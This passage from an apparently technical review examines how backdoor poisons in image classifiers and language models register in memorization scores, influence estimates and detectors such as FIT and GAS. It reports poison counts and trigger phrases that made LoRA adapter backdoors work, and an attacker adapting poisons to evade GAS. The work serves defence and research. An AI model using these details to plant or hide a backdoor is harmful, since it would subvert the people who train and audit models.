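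The same researchers ran a check with ordinary class labels. They flipped the labels of 200 of 5,000 candidate images from CIFAR-10, estimated Feldman's score with the same two-model design, and retrained without the highest-scoring images. As they removed more images, the network's features became more useful for classifying ImageNet pictures, up to about 200 removals, and then less useful. The peak near 200 suggests that the flipped images were near the top of the ranking, but it doesn't identify which images they had removed.

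The paper calls its altered data "poisoned", but the shuffled captions contained no trigger, and the two-model design would give misleading results if they had. Model $g$ was trained without any of the 500 mis-captioned pairs. This makes little difference with shuffled captions, because a model learns almost nothing about one wrong pairing from another. But if all 500 images had shared a trigger and a target caption, $f$ would have the backdoor and $g$ would not. CLIPMem would then measure the effect of the whole group, and every poison would score high even if $f$ had learned a single rule.

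### A single image with an unusual feature

The experiment closest to a backdoor with one poison is in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (Hartley and Tsaftaris, 2022). They were studying a privacy risk in which a hospital fails to remove a patient's name from one X-ray, and a network trained on the X-rays might learn to react to the name. To imitate this, they added a five-by-five-pixel letter "A" to the corner of one training image and kept its correct label. They did this with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and with two other image datasets.

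To test whether a network had learned the letter, they added it to other training images of the same class and compared the network's confidence in that class with its confidence when they added a random patch instead. They tried 100 different host images per dataset. For the five with the strongest effect on MNIST, the letter raised average confidence by 4 to 6 percentage points more than a random patch did, and the result on CIFAR-10 was similar. For some host images, confidence was lower with the letter than with the random patch, and the effect also changed with the random seed used in training. So a network can learn a feature from a single image, but an effect of this size would not give an attacker control over its predictions.

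Hartley and Tsaftaris also computed TracIn self-influence for two MNIST images before and after adding the letter. The image with the lowest self-influence in the dataset rose from $1.0\times10^{-13}$ to $7.5\times10^{4}$, and the one with the highest rose from $6.6\times10^{4}$ to $7.5\times10^{4}$. They conclude that a unique feature makes an image highly influential even if the rest of the image is easy to learn. Two images are weak evidence for this conclusion, and they provide little information about the memorization score. A network would almost certainly classify the easy digit correctly without training on it, so its memorization score would be close to zero despite its high self-influence.

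Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, varied the number of training images with the added pattern from one to several thousand. They too left the labels correct. When the pattern was a fixed set of random pixels, one to three examples among 50,000 or more were enough for the networks to associate it with the class. Adding the pattern to test images often raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1.

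They then tried membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training set. This is related to the leave-one-out effect, because an attacker has little to detect if training on an example barely changes the model's output on it. The guesses were generally more accurate for images with the pattern when there were few such images. This fits the idea that an example stands out less when others share its pattern, although membership inference is only a rough substitute for retraining without the example.

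In an appendix to *Stealth by Conformity*, McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025) report a result that seems to point the other way. They added a trigger to every MNIST image of the digit 0 and kept the labels correct. Membership inference worked better on these images than on ordinary digits, where earlier work had found it little better than chance. Thousands of zeros shared the trigger, so leaving out any one of them should have made almost no difference, and a membership test should have had little to detect.

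One possible explanation is the choice of comparison images. It is unclear from the paper whether the images from outside the training set also had the trigger. If they did not, the test could have succeeded by detecting the trigger's effect on the model's outputs rather than membership. Even if they did, the experiment shows that triggered images as a class are easier to identify, but does not measure what a single triggered image contributes.

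### Two unusual images that look alike

Low memorization scores can also be misleading. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of a training set with two nearly identical images that look unlike the rest of their class. A network may memorize both, but if one is left out, the network still learns the label from the other, so neither gets a high score.

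The size of the effect depends on how the score is estimated. Suppose that training on either image is enough to get both right, and that a network trained on neither always fails. The exact leave-one-out score of each image is then zero. In Feldman and Zhang's subset estimate, a network trained without one of the images has still been trained on the other about 70% of the time, which gives a score of $1-0.7=0.3$. With five such images instead of two, the other four are all missing from only $0.3^4$, or about 0.8%, of the subsets, and the estimated score drops to 0.008.

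The same paper proposes a measure that avoids this problem. It assigns an arbitrary label to every training image and trains an extra output layer to predict these labels from the network's internal features. The layer can predict them only to the extent that the features contain details specific to each image. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of these predictions correlated at just 0.08 with Feldman and Zhang's scores. Noise is unlikely to explain the low correlation, because repeated estimates of the new measure correlated with each other at about 0.9. Whether an image counts as memorized therefore depends heavily on the definition of memorization.

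The two-image example is hypothetical, but *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The dataset had 1,000 unique question-and-answer records, plus another 100 records in five versions each. The versions differed by one randomly replaced token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. The researchers fine-tuned 1,000 models on random halves of the data and defined a record's self-influence as how much lower its loss was, on average, when the training half included it.

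| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap between the model's answer and the true answer (BLEU, from 0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |

Near-duplicates cut self-influence by about two thirds, yet the models reproduced their answers far more closely than those of unique records. If the versions had been perfect substitutes, self-influence would have dropped to roughly a sixteenth of the unique records' value, or 0.09, because all four other versions are missing from only one in 16 random halves. The actual drop was smaller, so the models evidently still learned something from each version that they did not learn from the others.

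The pattern also occurs in unaltered data. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports a correlation of −0.39 between a text's memorization score and its number of near-duplicates, across about 38,000 texts that had at least one near-duplicate in the training set. Meeus and colleagues found two similar CIFAR-10 photographs where training on the second helped the model with the first as much as training on the first itself did (0.6681 and 0.6680).

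They suggest looking at the influence of every training example on a record, not just the record's influence on itself. For unique records, the largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest, while for records with near-duplicates it was only 1.3 times. Comparing influences this way could help find two or five poisons that support one another. It seems less promising for 75 poisons with a reliable backdoor, since all the influences between them would be small.

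A group of near-duplicate poisons could have low scores because the model learned a rule about the trigger, or because the poisons are so alike that the model memorized them as one exception. The scores can't distinguish these cases, but testing the model on new inputs can. A memorized cluster should affect only inputs that closely resemble it, while a rule should apply to any input with the trigger. Wang, Wang and colleagues use a similar test in their defence for text models. They find recurring elements in the training data, such as words, and add each one to samples that lack it. If enough predictions switch to a particular label, they treat the element as a trigger.

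### From labelling errors to backdoors

No published study appears to report Feldman and Zhang's memorization score for poisons that carry a backdoor trigger. Some work, such as *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025), studies planted inputs, but these are designed to score high, not to install a backdoor. The claim that poisons have high memorization scores therefore rests mostly on evidence from isolated labelling errors.

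This evidence applies well to a single dirty-label poison. A lone stop sign labelled "speed limit" should score high whether or not it has a yellow square. The same is true of poisons that are too few to make the backdoor work, or that each have a different trigger.

Mislabelled samples are a poor guide to clean-label poisons, whose labels are correct. The experiments with added letters and patterns are closer to this case, but they measured self-influence and membership inference rather than leave-one-out effects.

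Scores for labelling errors are also a poor guide to scores for a working backdoor. Suppose someone relabels 500 stop signs as "speed limit" and changes nothing else. Each wrong label contradicts the correctly labelled stop signs, and the other 499 relabelled images do little to make it predictable, so all 500 should score high. Now suppose the same 500 mislabelled images also have a yellow square. If the model learns a rule about the square, the scores should fall from near 1 to near 0, but if it stores each image as an exception, they should stay high. None of the studies above made this comparison.

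## Retraining experiments that vary the number of poisons

Experiments that vary the number of poisons in the training set are the closest published work to removing single poisons from a working backdoor and retraining. In the largest of these experiments, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. In most settings, each network trained on a random half of the poisoned dataset, so the number of poisons varied between networks and each poison was missing from about half of them.

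### Feature strength

Khaddaj and colleagues treat a trigger as a feature, meaning any property that an input either has or lacks. They measure a network's output by its margin, the raw score for an example's label minus the highest raw score for any other label. A positive margin means that the network predicts the example's label. A dirty-label poison carries the attacker's label, so a positive margin on a poison that the network was not trained on means that the backdoor works on that image.

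Let $g(k)$ be the average margin on a triggered training example that was left out of training, when the training set contained $k$ other triggered examples. The strength of the trigger at $k$ is what one more poison adds:

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

If the average margin is 2.00 with 250 poisons and 2.01 with 251 (invented numbers), the strength at 250 is 0.01.

Feature strength measures how the other poisons affect a network's output on a given poison, whereas the memorization score measures the effect of training on that poison itself. The memorization score compares networks that trained on the poison with networks that did not. Feature strength uses only networks that did not train on it, and compares those that trained on $k+1$ other poisons with those that trained on $k$.

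If a network stores every poison as an exception, training on the other poisons doesn't help it with a left-out one. Strength is then about zero at every $k$, the margin on the left-out poison stays low, and memorization scores are high. If the network learns a rule, strength is positive while it is still learning and drops to zero once further poisons add nothing. By then the margin is high and memorization scores should be low. Strength can therefore be zero in both cases, and the margin is needed to tell them apart.

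In a first experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 500 training images, a random 1%, and changed their labels to one target class. The margin on poisons left out of training rose steadily with the number of other poisons in the training set, while the margin on clean images did not change. This is the most direct retraining evidence that networks learn something general about a trigger, because if they stored each poison as a separate exception, training on other poisons would not raise the margin on a left-out one.

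The experiment covers only a narrow range of poison counts. A random half of the data contains about 250 of the 500 poisons, and rarely fewer than 220 or more than 280, so the experiment does not show what happens with one poison or with ten. A rising margin also may not change any predictions. If it goes from −4 to −3, the model still does not give the answer the attacker wants.

### When one more poison adds nothing

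The researchers next checked whether the trigger was the strongest feature in each of their eight poisoned datasets. For every training image, they estimated how much its margin depended on the poisons as a group. They evaluated this estimate by its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen poison above a randomly chosen clean image. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. Because the calculation uses the true list of poisons, it tests the theory behind their detector but is not a way to find poisons.

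The AUROC was between 97.0% and 99.9% in seven settings and 60.9% in the eighth, a dirty-label attack that poisoned 5% of the data. That dataset had about 2,500 poisons, so a random half had about 1,250. At that level, the margin on left-out poisons no longer changed with the number of other poisons, so the backdoor was saturated and its strength was essentially zero.

Khaddaj and colleagues then retrained on random subsets containing 30% of the data, with about 750 poisons in each. Strength was much higher, and the AUROC rose from a nearly useless level to 99.34%. Both runs used the same poisoned dataset and differed only in the number of poisons and the amount of clean data in each training subset.

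Their theoretical argument leaves room for exactly this failure. If there are $p$ poisons in all, the strengths at each step add up to the total rise in the margin:

$$s(0)+s(1)+\dots+s(p-1)=g(p)-g(0).$$

A working backdoor makes the right-hand side large, so strength must be substantial at some number of poisons between 0 and $p$, but it need not be at $p/2$, where an experiment on random halves measures it. The average step also shrinks as the attacker adds poisons. A total rise of 10 averages 0.1 per poison with 100 poisons and 0.004 with 2,500.

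The memorization score should be low in the saturated setting too. When a network was trained on all the data, the backdoor worked on 96.4% of triggered test images, so the average score is at most about 0.04 by the relation derived earlier. The 100,000 networks would have allowed a direct estimate, because each poison was in the training data of only half of them, but the paper does not report one.

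However, an attack can have a high success rate without saturating the margin. Another dirty-label attack, which also poisoned 5% of the data but used a different trigger, succeeded 99.2% of the time. Its AUROC on random halves was 97.7%, so strength had not vanished there, possibly because the margin can keep growing after the predictions have stopped changing. A memorization score based on correct answers would miss that growth.

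The curve can also flatten while the backdoor is still unreliable. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) varied the share of poisons in three text datasets, using a writing style as the trigger. On IMDB film reviews, attack success was close to 100% with only 1% or 2% of the data poisoned. On a hate-speech dataset, it rose from 0% to 60% as the share went from 0.5% to 10%, with shrinking gains past 5%. If a dirty-label attack levelled off at 60%, one more poison would barely raise attack success on new inputs, yet the poisons' average memorization score could be as high as 0.4. The model would have learned a rule that covers some triggered inputs, and it could still be memorizing the poisons that the rule does not cover.

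### Finding poisons by their support for one another

Khaddaj and colleagues used feature strength to build a detector that works without knowledge of the trigger. It searches for a group of training examples that raise one another's margins.

1. For each training image $z$, they fit a linear model that predicts the margin on $z$ from the list of images in the training subset. The model has one weight $w_z[j]$ for every training image $j$, an estimate of how much training on $j$ raises the margin on $z$. These are called datamodel weights, after a method by Ilyas and colleagues. With 50,000 images there are 2.5 billion of them.

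2. They define how strongly a group $G$ of $p$ images supports itself. For each member, they take the average weight from images in the group and subtract the average weight from the other $n-p$ images. Then they average over the members:

$$\text{support}(G)=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\in G}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j\in G}w_z[j]-\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{j\notin G}w_z[j]\right).$$

3. They search for groups with high support. An exact search is computationally intractable, and a defender doesn't know $p$ anyway. So they try ten group sizes, from 10 and 20 up to 5,120. For each size they start from a random group, repeatedly make the swap of a member for a non-member that helps most, and stop when no swap helps. They do this from 1,000 random starts per size.

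4. Every image then gets a score that counts how often it ended up in one of these groups. An appearance in a group of size $k$ adds $1/k$, so small groups count for more.

5. They delete the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% in the saturated setting) and train a new network on the rest.

The formula in the second step estimates feature strength. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if the linear models are accurate enough and the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature of the same size, the group of $p$ images with the most support is exactly the set of poisons.

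A detector of this kind relies little on self-influence. A mislabelled photograph may have a large effect on its own margin, but that effect is only one of the $p$ weights in its average. Poisons that share a trigger also support one another, even when each has little effect individually, whereas unrelated labelling errors do not.

The results below are for networks trained before and after the deletion. Accuracy is the share of triggered test images that the network still assigns to their true class. The "altered" clean-label attacks make the image content harder to recognize, using the method from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*.

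| Attack | Share poisoned | Detector AUROC | Accuracy on triggered images, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dirty-label, first trigger | 1.5% | 94.3% | 19.9% → 85.1% | 87.9% → 0.8% |
| Dirty-label, first trigger (saturated) | 5% | 92.3% | 12.9% → 83.1% | 96.4% → 1.4% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger | 1.5% | 74.4% | 49.6% → 84.1% | 50.5% → 1.2% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger | 5% | 80.2% | 10.7% → 83.7% | 99.2% → 2.3% |
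| Clean-label, altered | 1.5% | 93.4% | 75.6% → 83.7% | 15.7% → 0.9% |
| Clean-label, altered | 5% | 93.2% | 41.9% → 84.8% | 58.6% → 0.8% |
| Clean-label, unaltered | 5% | 91.1% | 71.7% → 84.0% | 26.1% → 3.6% |
| Clean-label, unaltered | 10% | 95.5% | 52.1% → 84.7% | 50.6% → 3.4% |

The deletion brought attack success below 4% in every setting. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, because in several settings most of the deleted images were clean. With 1.5% of the data poisoned, for example, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 deleted images were clean.

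The detector also prevented the backdoor without finding every poison. In the third row, an AUROC of 74.4% is too low for all 750 poisons to have ranked in the top tenth. At least about 130 must have stayed in the training data, and by the same arithmetic, so did more than 350 of the 2,500 in the fourth row. The retrained networks still gave the attacker's label only 1% to 2% of the time. Perhaps the remaining poisons were too few to install the backdoor, or were the ones that had influenced the networks least.

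Inverse Self-Paced Learning, a rival method by Jin and colleagues, did as well or better in most settings. It assumes that poisons do not help a model classify clean data. It held attack success below 1% in the first six settings, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. It did worse on the two unaltered clean-label attacks, where 9.9% and 26.1% of attacks still succeeded. Two methods that look for outliers or clusters in a network's internal activity mostly failed on the dirty-label attacks. One of them, Spectral Signatures, left attack success above 95% in both dirty-label settings with 5% poisons.

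*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) tests a related problem, in which the defender tries to trace a triggered test image back to the poisons responsible. Each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had its own trigger and 50 poisons. Influence-based methods did poorly at retrieving the right 50, while the paper's own information-theoretic method found nearly all of them. The poor results fit the idea that each of 50 similar poisons has little influence individually, but the influence methods could also have failed because they are approximations.

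### Cost and the strongest-feature assumption

Each setting took Khaddaj and colleagues only about a day on 16 V100 graphics processors, because a ResNet-9 trains on these tiny images in about 40 seconds and each processor trained three networks at a time. The number of runs is 25 times what Feldman and Zhang used to estimate memorization scores on CIFAR-100. Repeating this with a large language model would be infeasible, since even a handful of full training runs is expensive.

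The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature is harder to assess. Khaddaj and colleagues defend it by arguing that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's feature first. This works as a definition of what the detector should find, but it is less useful to someone who wants to remove one particular attack. If an ordinary feature is stronger than the trigger, the detector may delete legitimate examples and leave the poisons.

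An attacker can also weaken the signal by adding more poisons, as the saturated setting shows. The researchers remedied this by training on smaller subsets, but they diagnosed the problem by plotting the margins of known poisons, which a defender can't do without knowing which examples are poisoned. A defender could repeat the whole procedure with several subset sizes, but each size takes about a day of computing, and smaller subsets also produce less accurate networks.

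At the other extreme, the detector is poorly suited to attacks with very few poisons, because it searches for groups of at least ten. For the one-poison attacks that Peinemann and colleagues analysed, a high memorization score would be a more natural signal.

### Changing the poisons' weight

Adding poisons increases their total effect on the model and also makes the set more varied. Cinà and colleagues isolate the first change by keeping the set of poisons fixed and raising $\beta$, the weight on its loss, from 0 to 1, retraining the classifier as $\beta$ increases. They call the plot of the loss on triggered test inputs against $\beta$ a backdoor learning curve. If the curve drops steeply, the classifier learns the backdoor while the poisons' loss still has little weight.

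Most of their experiments used simple classifiers, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, on two-class problems with 1,500 training images. They poisoned 1%, 10% or 20% of the data. The curves dropped faster with more poisons, with a larger or more visible trigger, and with a more complex classifier, which in these experiments mainly meant one with weaker regularization (a smaller penalty on large weights). Strongly regularized classifiers had much flatter curves.

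With larger triggers, fewer settings also produced a classifier that was accurate on clean images but resistant to the backdoor. This does not conflict with Flynn and colleagues' finding that a stronger trigger can backfire, because they strengthened the trigger only in training.

Complexity also mattered in deep networks. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. After ten passes through the data, the attack success rates were as follows.

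| Share poisoned | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 41.6% | 72.0% |
| 15% | 88.0% | 94.4% |

Training for 50 passes instead of 10 raised all four figures by 1 to 11 percentage points. Accuracy on clean images was above 95% throughout.

These networks show a kind of saturation in $\beta$. Cinà and colleagues report how steeply the loss falls between $\beta=0$ and several other values, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Reversing the rescaling gives the drop in loss. For ResNet-18 with 5% poisons and ten passes, the loss on triggered images fell by about 1.4 at $\beta=0.01$, 5.0 at $\beta=0.1$, and 6.5 at $\beta=1$, so roughly three quarters of the drop had occurred when the poisons had a tenth of their full weight. Around $\beta=1$, a small change in their weight would have had little effect, as with adding one more poison in the saturated CIFAR-10 setting.

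The initial slope was a poor predictor of attack success. On the squeezed scale, the slope measured at $\beta=0.01$ was above 0.995 for every network, although attack success ranged from 42% to 95%. Influence functions may have the same problem, since they add up to the slope at $\beta=0$. The squeezed scale hides some real differences between the networks, but even the slopes measured over the full range from 0 to 1 did not rank them by attack success.

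Greater model complexity probably makes it easier both to memorize exceptions and to learn a general rule about the trigger, and these curves do not separate the two effects. Cinà and colleagues expected complex models to give more importance to outlying samples, including backdoored ones. But they measured loss and accuracy on new triggered inputs, which a model can only classify as the attacker intends by responding to the trigger. In their linear classifiers trained directly on pixels, the poisoned model put large weights on the corner of the image where the trigger sat. Such a classifier has one weight per pixel and applies it to every image, so it has learned a rule about that corner.

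They also used influence functions to find the seven training images that most affected the prediction for a test image with the trigger. Many of the seven contained the trigger when the classifier was complex, but not when it was simple. These results concern cross-influence and don't show how much each poison affected its own prediction.

### From 5 to 50 poisons in a language model

The CIFAR-10 experiments measured strength with hundreds of poisons. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* covers smaller numbers of poisons. It trains adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, to label prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are texts meant to override a model's instructions. The clean training set has 546 examples. Each poison is a copy of an injection with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" added to the front and the label changed to benign. (RFCs are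 numbered documents that set internet standards.) The original injection stays in the training data with its correct label.

Attack success is the share of 60 unseen injections that the adapter classifies as benign when they begin with the trigger. It was at most 2% with 3, 5 or 10 poisons, as it was for a clean adapter. Over three training runs at each count, it averaged 31% with 15 poisons, 46% with 18, 73% with 20 and 94% with 24. It was 100% with 25 and with 50. Accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed at any of these counts.

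Between 15 and 24 poisons, each additional poison raised attack success by about 7 percentage points on average. Between 25 and 50, additional poisons could not raise it further. If the adapters fit their poisons, the same relation implies that the average memorization score should fall from nearly 1 with ten poisons to below 0.1 with 25. It may fall more slowly in practice, because a left-out poison competes with the correctly labelled original.

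The study then replaced the trigger with other prefixes that the adapters had not been trained on. The table shows the percentage of injections that one adapter at each poison count classified as benign. The results for the exact trigger differ from the three-run averages because each comes from a single adapter.

| Prefix | 5 poisons | 15 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The exact trigger | 0 | 25 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
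| The trigger with changed capitals, spacing or punctuation | 0 | 20 | 43 | 98 | 100 |
| Other RFC references with a section number | 0 | 16 | 26 | 92 | 96 |
| RFC references without a section number | 0 | 11 | 20 | 81 | 90 |
| Other technical standards with a section number | 0 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 17 |
| Random rare phrases | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With 25 or more poisons, nearly any reference to an RFC activated the backdoor, although the attacker had used only one RFC number. References to other standards had much less effect, even when they had the same form. The adapter had evidently learned to respond to "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general.

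### From exceptions to a rule?

The study describes the change as a move from memorizing the literal trigger to abstracting from it. Other RFC references with a section number, which were not in the training data, were 64% as effective as the exact trigger with 15 poisons, 49% with 20 and 92% with 25. The description may be right, but a steady move towards abstraction should not include a dip at 20 poisons. With only one adapter at each count, the dip could easily be chance.

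Memorizing a trigger phrase is also different from memorizing poisons. With 15 poisons, the backdoor already worked on about three in ten injections that were not in the training data. We would not expect an adapter that had stored 15 separate exceptions to react to those prompts. The change in the table between 15 and 25 poisons looks more like a narrow, unreliable rule becoming broad and reliable.

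If there is a stage at which the model stores exceptions, it should come earlier, at 10 poisons or fewer. Adapters trained on that few poisons show no effect on new prompts, as the exception account predicts. But the same result would appear if the adapters had failed to learn the poisons at all, in which case the poisons' memorization scores would be near zero. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it reports results on test prompts but not on the poisons themselves. Checking whether a ten-poison adapter calls its own ten poisons benign would help, and it would require no retraining.

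The poison counts are specific to one model and one set-up. In the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, the attack succeeded 26% of the time on average with five poisons, ranging from 3% to 58% across runs, and 96% of the time with 15. Halving the adapter's rank, which controls how many extra weights it has, cut attack success with 25 poisons from 100% to 53% without reducing accuracy on clean prompts. This resembles the effect of regularization in the experiments by Cinà and colleagues.

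A model can also learn a rule quite different from the one the attacker intended. In Llama 3.2 1B, two of three adapters trained on 25 poisons responded to prefixes that began with the lowercase letters "per", and hardly at all to others. The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked 85% to 90% of the time. No poison contained that phrase, so the adapters had clearly learned a rule, but a search for a rule about RFCs would have missed it.

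Adding more poisons also does not always produce a broad rule. When the study used a longer trigger made up mostly of common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", 25 poisons gave an average attack success rate of 79%. Slightly altered versions of the phrase still worked more than half the time, but unrelated prefixes almost never did. Souly and colleagues found similar precision in larger models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and in a separate experiment trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German. Prompts with a similar-looking but different trigger mostly failed to activate either backdoor. A model that responds only to a narrow range of triggers may therefore still have learned a rule that applies to any prompt containing the exact trigger.

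In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to produce the backdoor at every model size, but 100 were not enough at any size. Within a training run, the backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisons regardless of model size. Models needed more poisons in total when each batch contained many of them. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. If so, the number of poisons partly reflects the number of updates, and a model might treat the same poisons as exceptions early in training and as examples of a rule later.

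## Gradient-based influence scores in image classifiers

Few defenders can train 100,000 networks, so most influence-based detectors use gradients from a single training run. A poison's gradient score can be low because removing that one poison would change little. It can also be low because the network fits the poison well, even when the poison and others like it control the network's predictions.

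### The low-loss penalty

In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call this second problem the low-loss penalty. They demonstrated it on a task they had made unrealistically easy. They took the 10,000 frog and airplane photographs from the CIFAR-10 training set, added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled "airplane", and trained networks to classify each image as a frog or an airplane. The set-up works like a crude backdoor in which the whole zero is the trigger.

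Networks trained with the 150 zeros classified every test zero as an airplane, while networks trained without them split test zeros almost evenly between the two classes. The 150 zeros together therefore caused the airplane predictions, and a good cross-influence score for a test zero should rank them highest.

The researchers trained 30 networks and, for each one, estimated the influence of every training image on a randomly chosen test zero. They ranked the images by influence and evaluated the rankings by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisons, and recall is the share of poisons that are flagged. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, and a random one has an AUPRC equal to the share of poisons, about 0.015 here. When poisons are rare, AUPRC is a stricter test than AUROC. If 150 photographs ranked above all 150 zeros,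 the AUROC would still be 0.985, but the AUPRC would be only about 0.31.

None of the four standard estimators consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential images. The four were influence functions, two versions of TracIn, and representer points, which use only the network's last layer. Influence functions ranked frogs highest, although frogs belong to the other class.

The networks had fitted the zeros too well. During most of training, the typical loss on a zero was several orders of magnitude smaller than on a photograph, and the lengths of the gradients followed the losses closely. The chain rule explains the connection. If $a$ is the network's raw output and $\ell$ is the loss computed from it, then

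$$\nabla_\theta L(z)=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta}.$$

The term $\partial a/\partial\theta$ describes how the output depends on the parameters. The term $\partial\ell/\partial a$, which we can call the error factor, describes how much the loss would change if the output changed. For the logistic loss, a standard choice with two classes, its size is

$$\left|\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial a}\right| = 1-p = 1-e^{-\ell},$$

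where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the example's label. When the loss is small, the error factor is approximately equal to it. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that for networks with a single output and a broad class of convex losses, a lower loss always means a smaller error factor. With several outputs there are some exceptions.

Suppose a photograph has a loss of 0.1 and an image of a zero has a loss of 0.0001. Their error factors are 0.095 and 0.0001, so the zero's gradient is about 1/950 as long as the photograph's if the two images are otherwise alike. A photograph that only slightly resembles the test zero can then outrank a training zero that closely matches it.

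The penalty is even larger for self-influence, which multiplies the gradient by itself and so contains the training example's error factor twice, whereas cross-influence contains it once. In this example, the zero's self-influence would be about 900,000 times smaller than the photograph's.

Estimators that use only the finished network did worst on this test, because by then the loss on the zeros was very small. TracInCP, which did best of the four, also uses earlier checkpoints, including some at which the network had not yet fitted the zeros. The other version of TracIn measures an example's influence only at the steps that train on it, so its scores depend on batch order. The median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude within the third pass through the data, so two identical zeros in different batches could get very different scores.

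### Dividing by the gradient's length

The remedy that Hammoudeh and Lowd propose is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. They call this renormalization. Applied to TracInCP, it gives a score named GAS, for gradient aggregated similarity. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out a constant for the batch size, it is

$$\text{GAS}(z,z')=\sum_{c=1}^{k}\eta_c\,\frac{g_c(z)\cdot g_c(z')}{\lVert g_c(z)\rVert\,\lVert g_c(z')\rVert}.$$

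Each term in GAS is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, weighted by the learning rate. Suppose a test image of the digit zero has a gradient of length 1. A training image of a zero has a gradient of length 0.01 and a cosine of 0.9 with the test gradient, while a training photograph has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.05. At a single checkpoint, ignoring the learning rate, TracInCP gives the training zero a score of 0.009 and the photograph 0.05. GAS gives them 0.9 and 0.05, so it ranks the zero higher.

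In the experiment with the zeros, renormalization improved all four estimators, and each then consistently ranked zeros in all of its top five places. GAS did best by a wide margin. The largest improvement in AUPRC was 25-fold, so that estimator had scored at most 0.04 before renormalization.

This repair cannot rescue self-influence. When $z'=z$, the two gradients are identical, their cosine is 1, and

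$$\text{GAS}(z,z)=\sum_{c=1}^{k}\eta_c.$$

TracIn self-influence depends only on the lengths of an example's gradients, so dividing by those lengths gives every training example the same score, whether it is poisoned or clean.

Renormalized influence functions differ slightly because they still depend on the Hessian. If $u$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, the self-influence becomes $u^\top H^{-1}u$, which depends on the gradient's direction but not on the loss. In the earlier ridge-regression example with $k$ poisons and penalty $\lambda=1$, this equals $1/(2(k+1))$, which falls from 0.25 with one poison to about 0.005 with 100. A low loss no longer reduces a poison's score, but the score still falls when many other poisons have gradients in the same direction.

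### GAS on backdoors

Hammoudeh and Lowd then tested GAS on published attacks, including one backdoor in image classifiers and one in speech recognition. The image attack used pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with 150 poisons among 10,000 training images. Its trigger was one altered pixel, four altered pixels or a noise pattern blended into the picture. The speech trigger was a short burst of white noise before a spoken digit, which made the network report the next digit up.

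They also found that gradient length did not reliably distinguish poisons from clean training examples. In the speech data, some clean recordings had longer gradients than any poison. This is fairly direct evidence that sorting by TracIn self-influence would not have isolated these poisons.

A procedure called FIT finds a triggered test input to start from. A defender supplies a set of test inputs, and FIT computes the GAS score of every training example on each of them. The scores usually form a rough bell curve, but for a triggered input, the poisons form a separate clump at the high end. FIT picks the test input with the most unusual upper tail, removes the training examples in that tail, and retrains the network. It repeats the removal and retraining until the network no longer gives the attacker's output on that input.

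The defender needs the training data, saved checkpoints, and a set of test inputs, at least one of which contains the trigger. The defender doesn't need to know which inputs contain it or have any data known to be clean. FIT identified the triggered inputs almost perfectly for both backdoors.

In a separate test of the removal step, the researchers started from a randomly chosen triggered input. For the image backdoor, the procedure removed 87.6% of the poisons (about 131) and 0.5% of the clean images (about 49). The procedure guarantees zero attack success on the chosen input, so the overall attack success rate is a better measure, and it fell from 90.5% to 11.9%. For the speech backdoor, the procedure removed 98.4% of the poisons and 0.07% of the clean recordings, and overall attack success fell from 100% to 4.7%.

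A variant of GAS divides each layer's gradient by that gradient's length. In one of the image experiments, the first and last layers contained 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the full gradient's length, so they could outweigh the other layers. With this variant, FIT removed 92.3% of the poisoned images in the image backdoor attack and 0.73% of the clean images, and the overall attack success rate fell to 6.7%.

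### An attacker who knows about GAS

An attacker could try to make poisons whose gradients look ordinary. For the image backdoor, Hammoudeh and Lowd let the attacker choose which images to poison, favouring those that already had low GAS scores on a target. They also gave the attacker the network's initial parameters. The AUPRC for finding the poisons was still 0.93, about 7% below its usual value.

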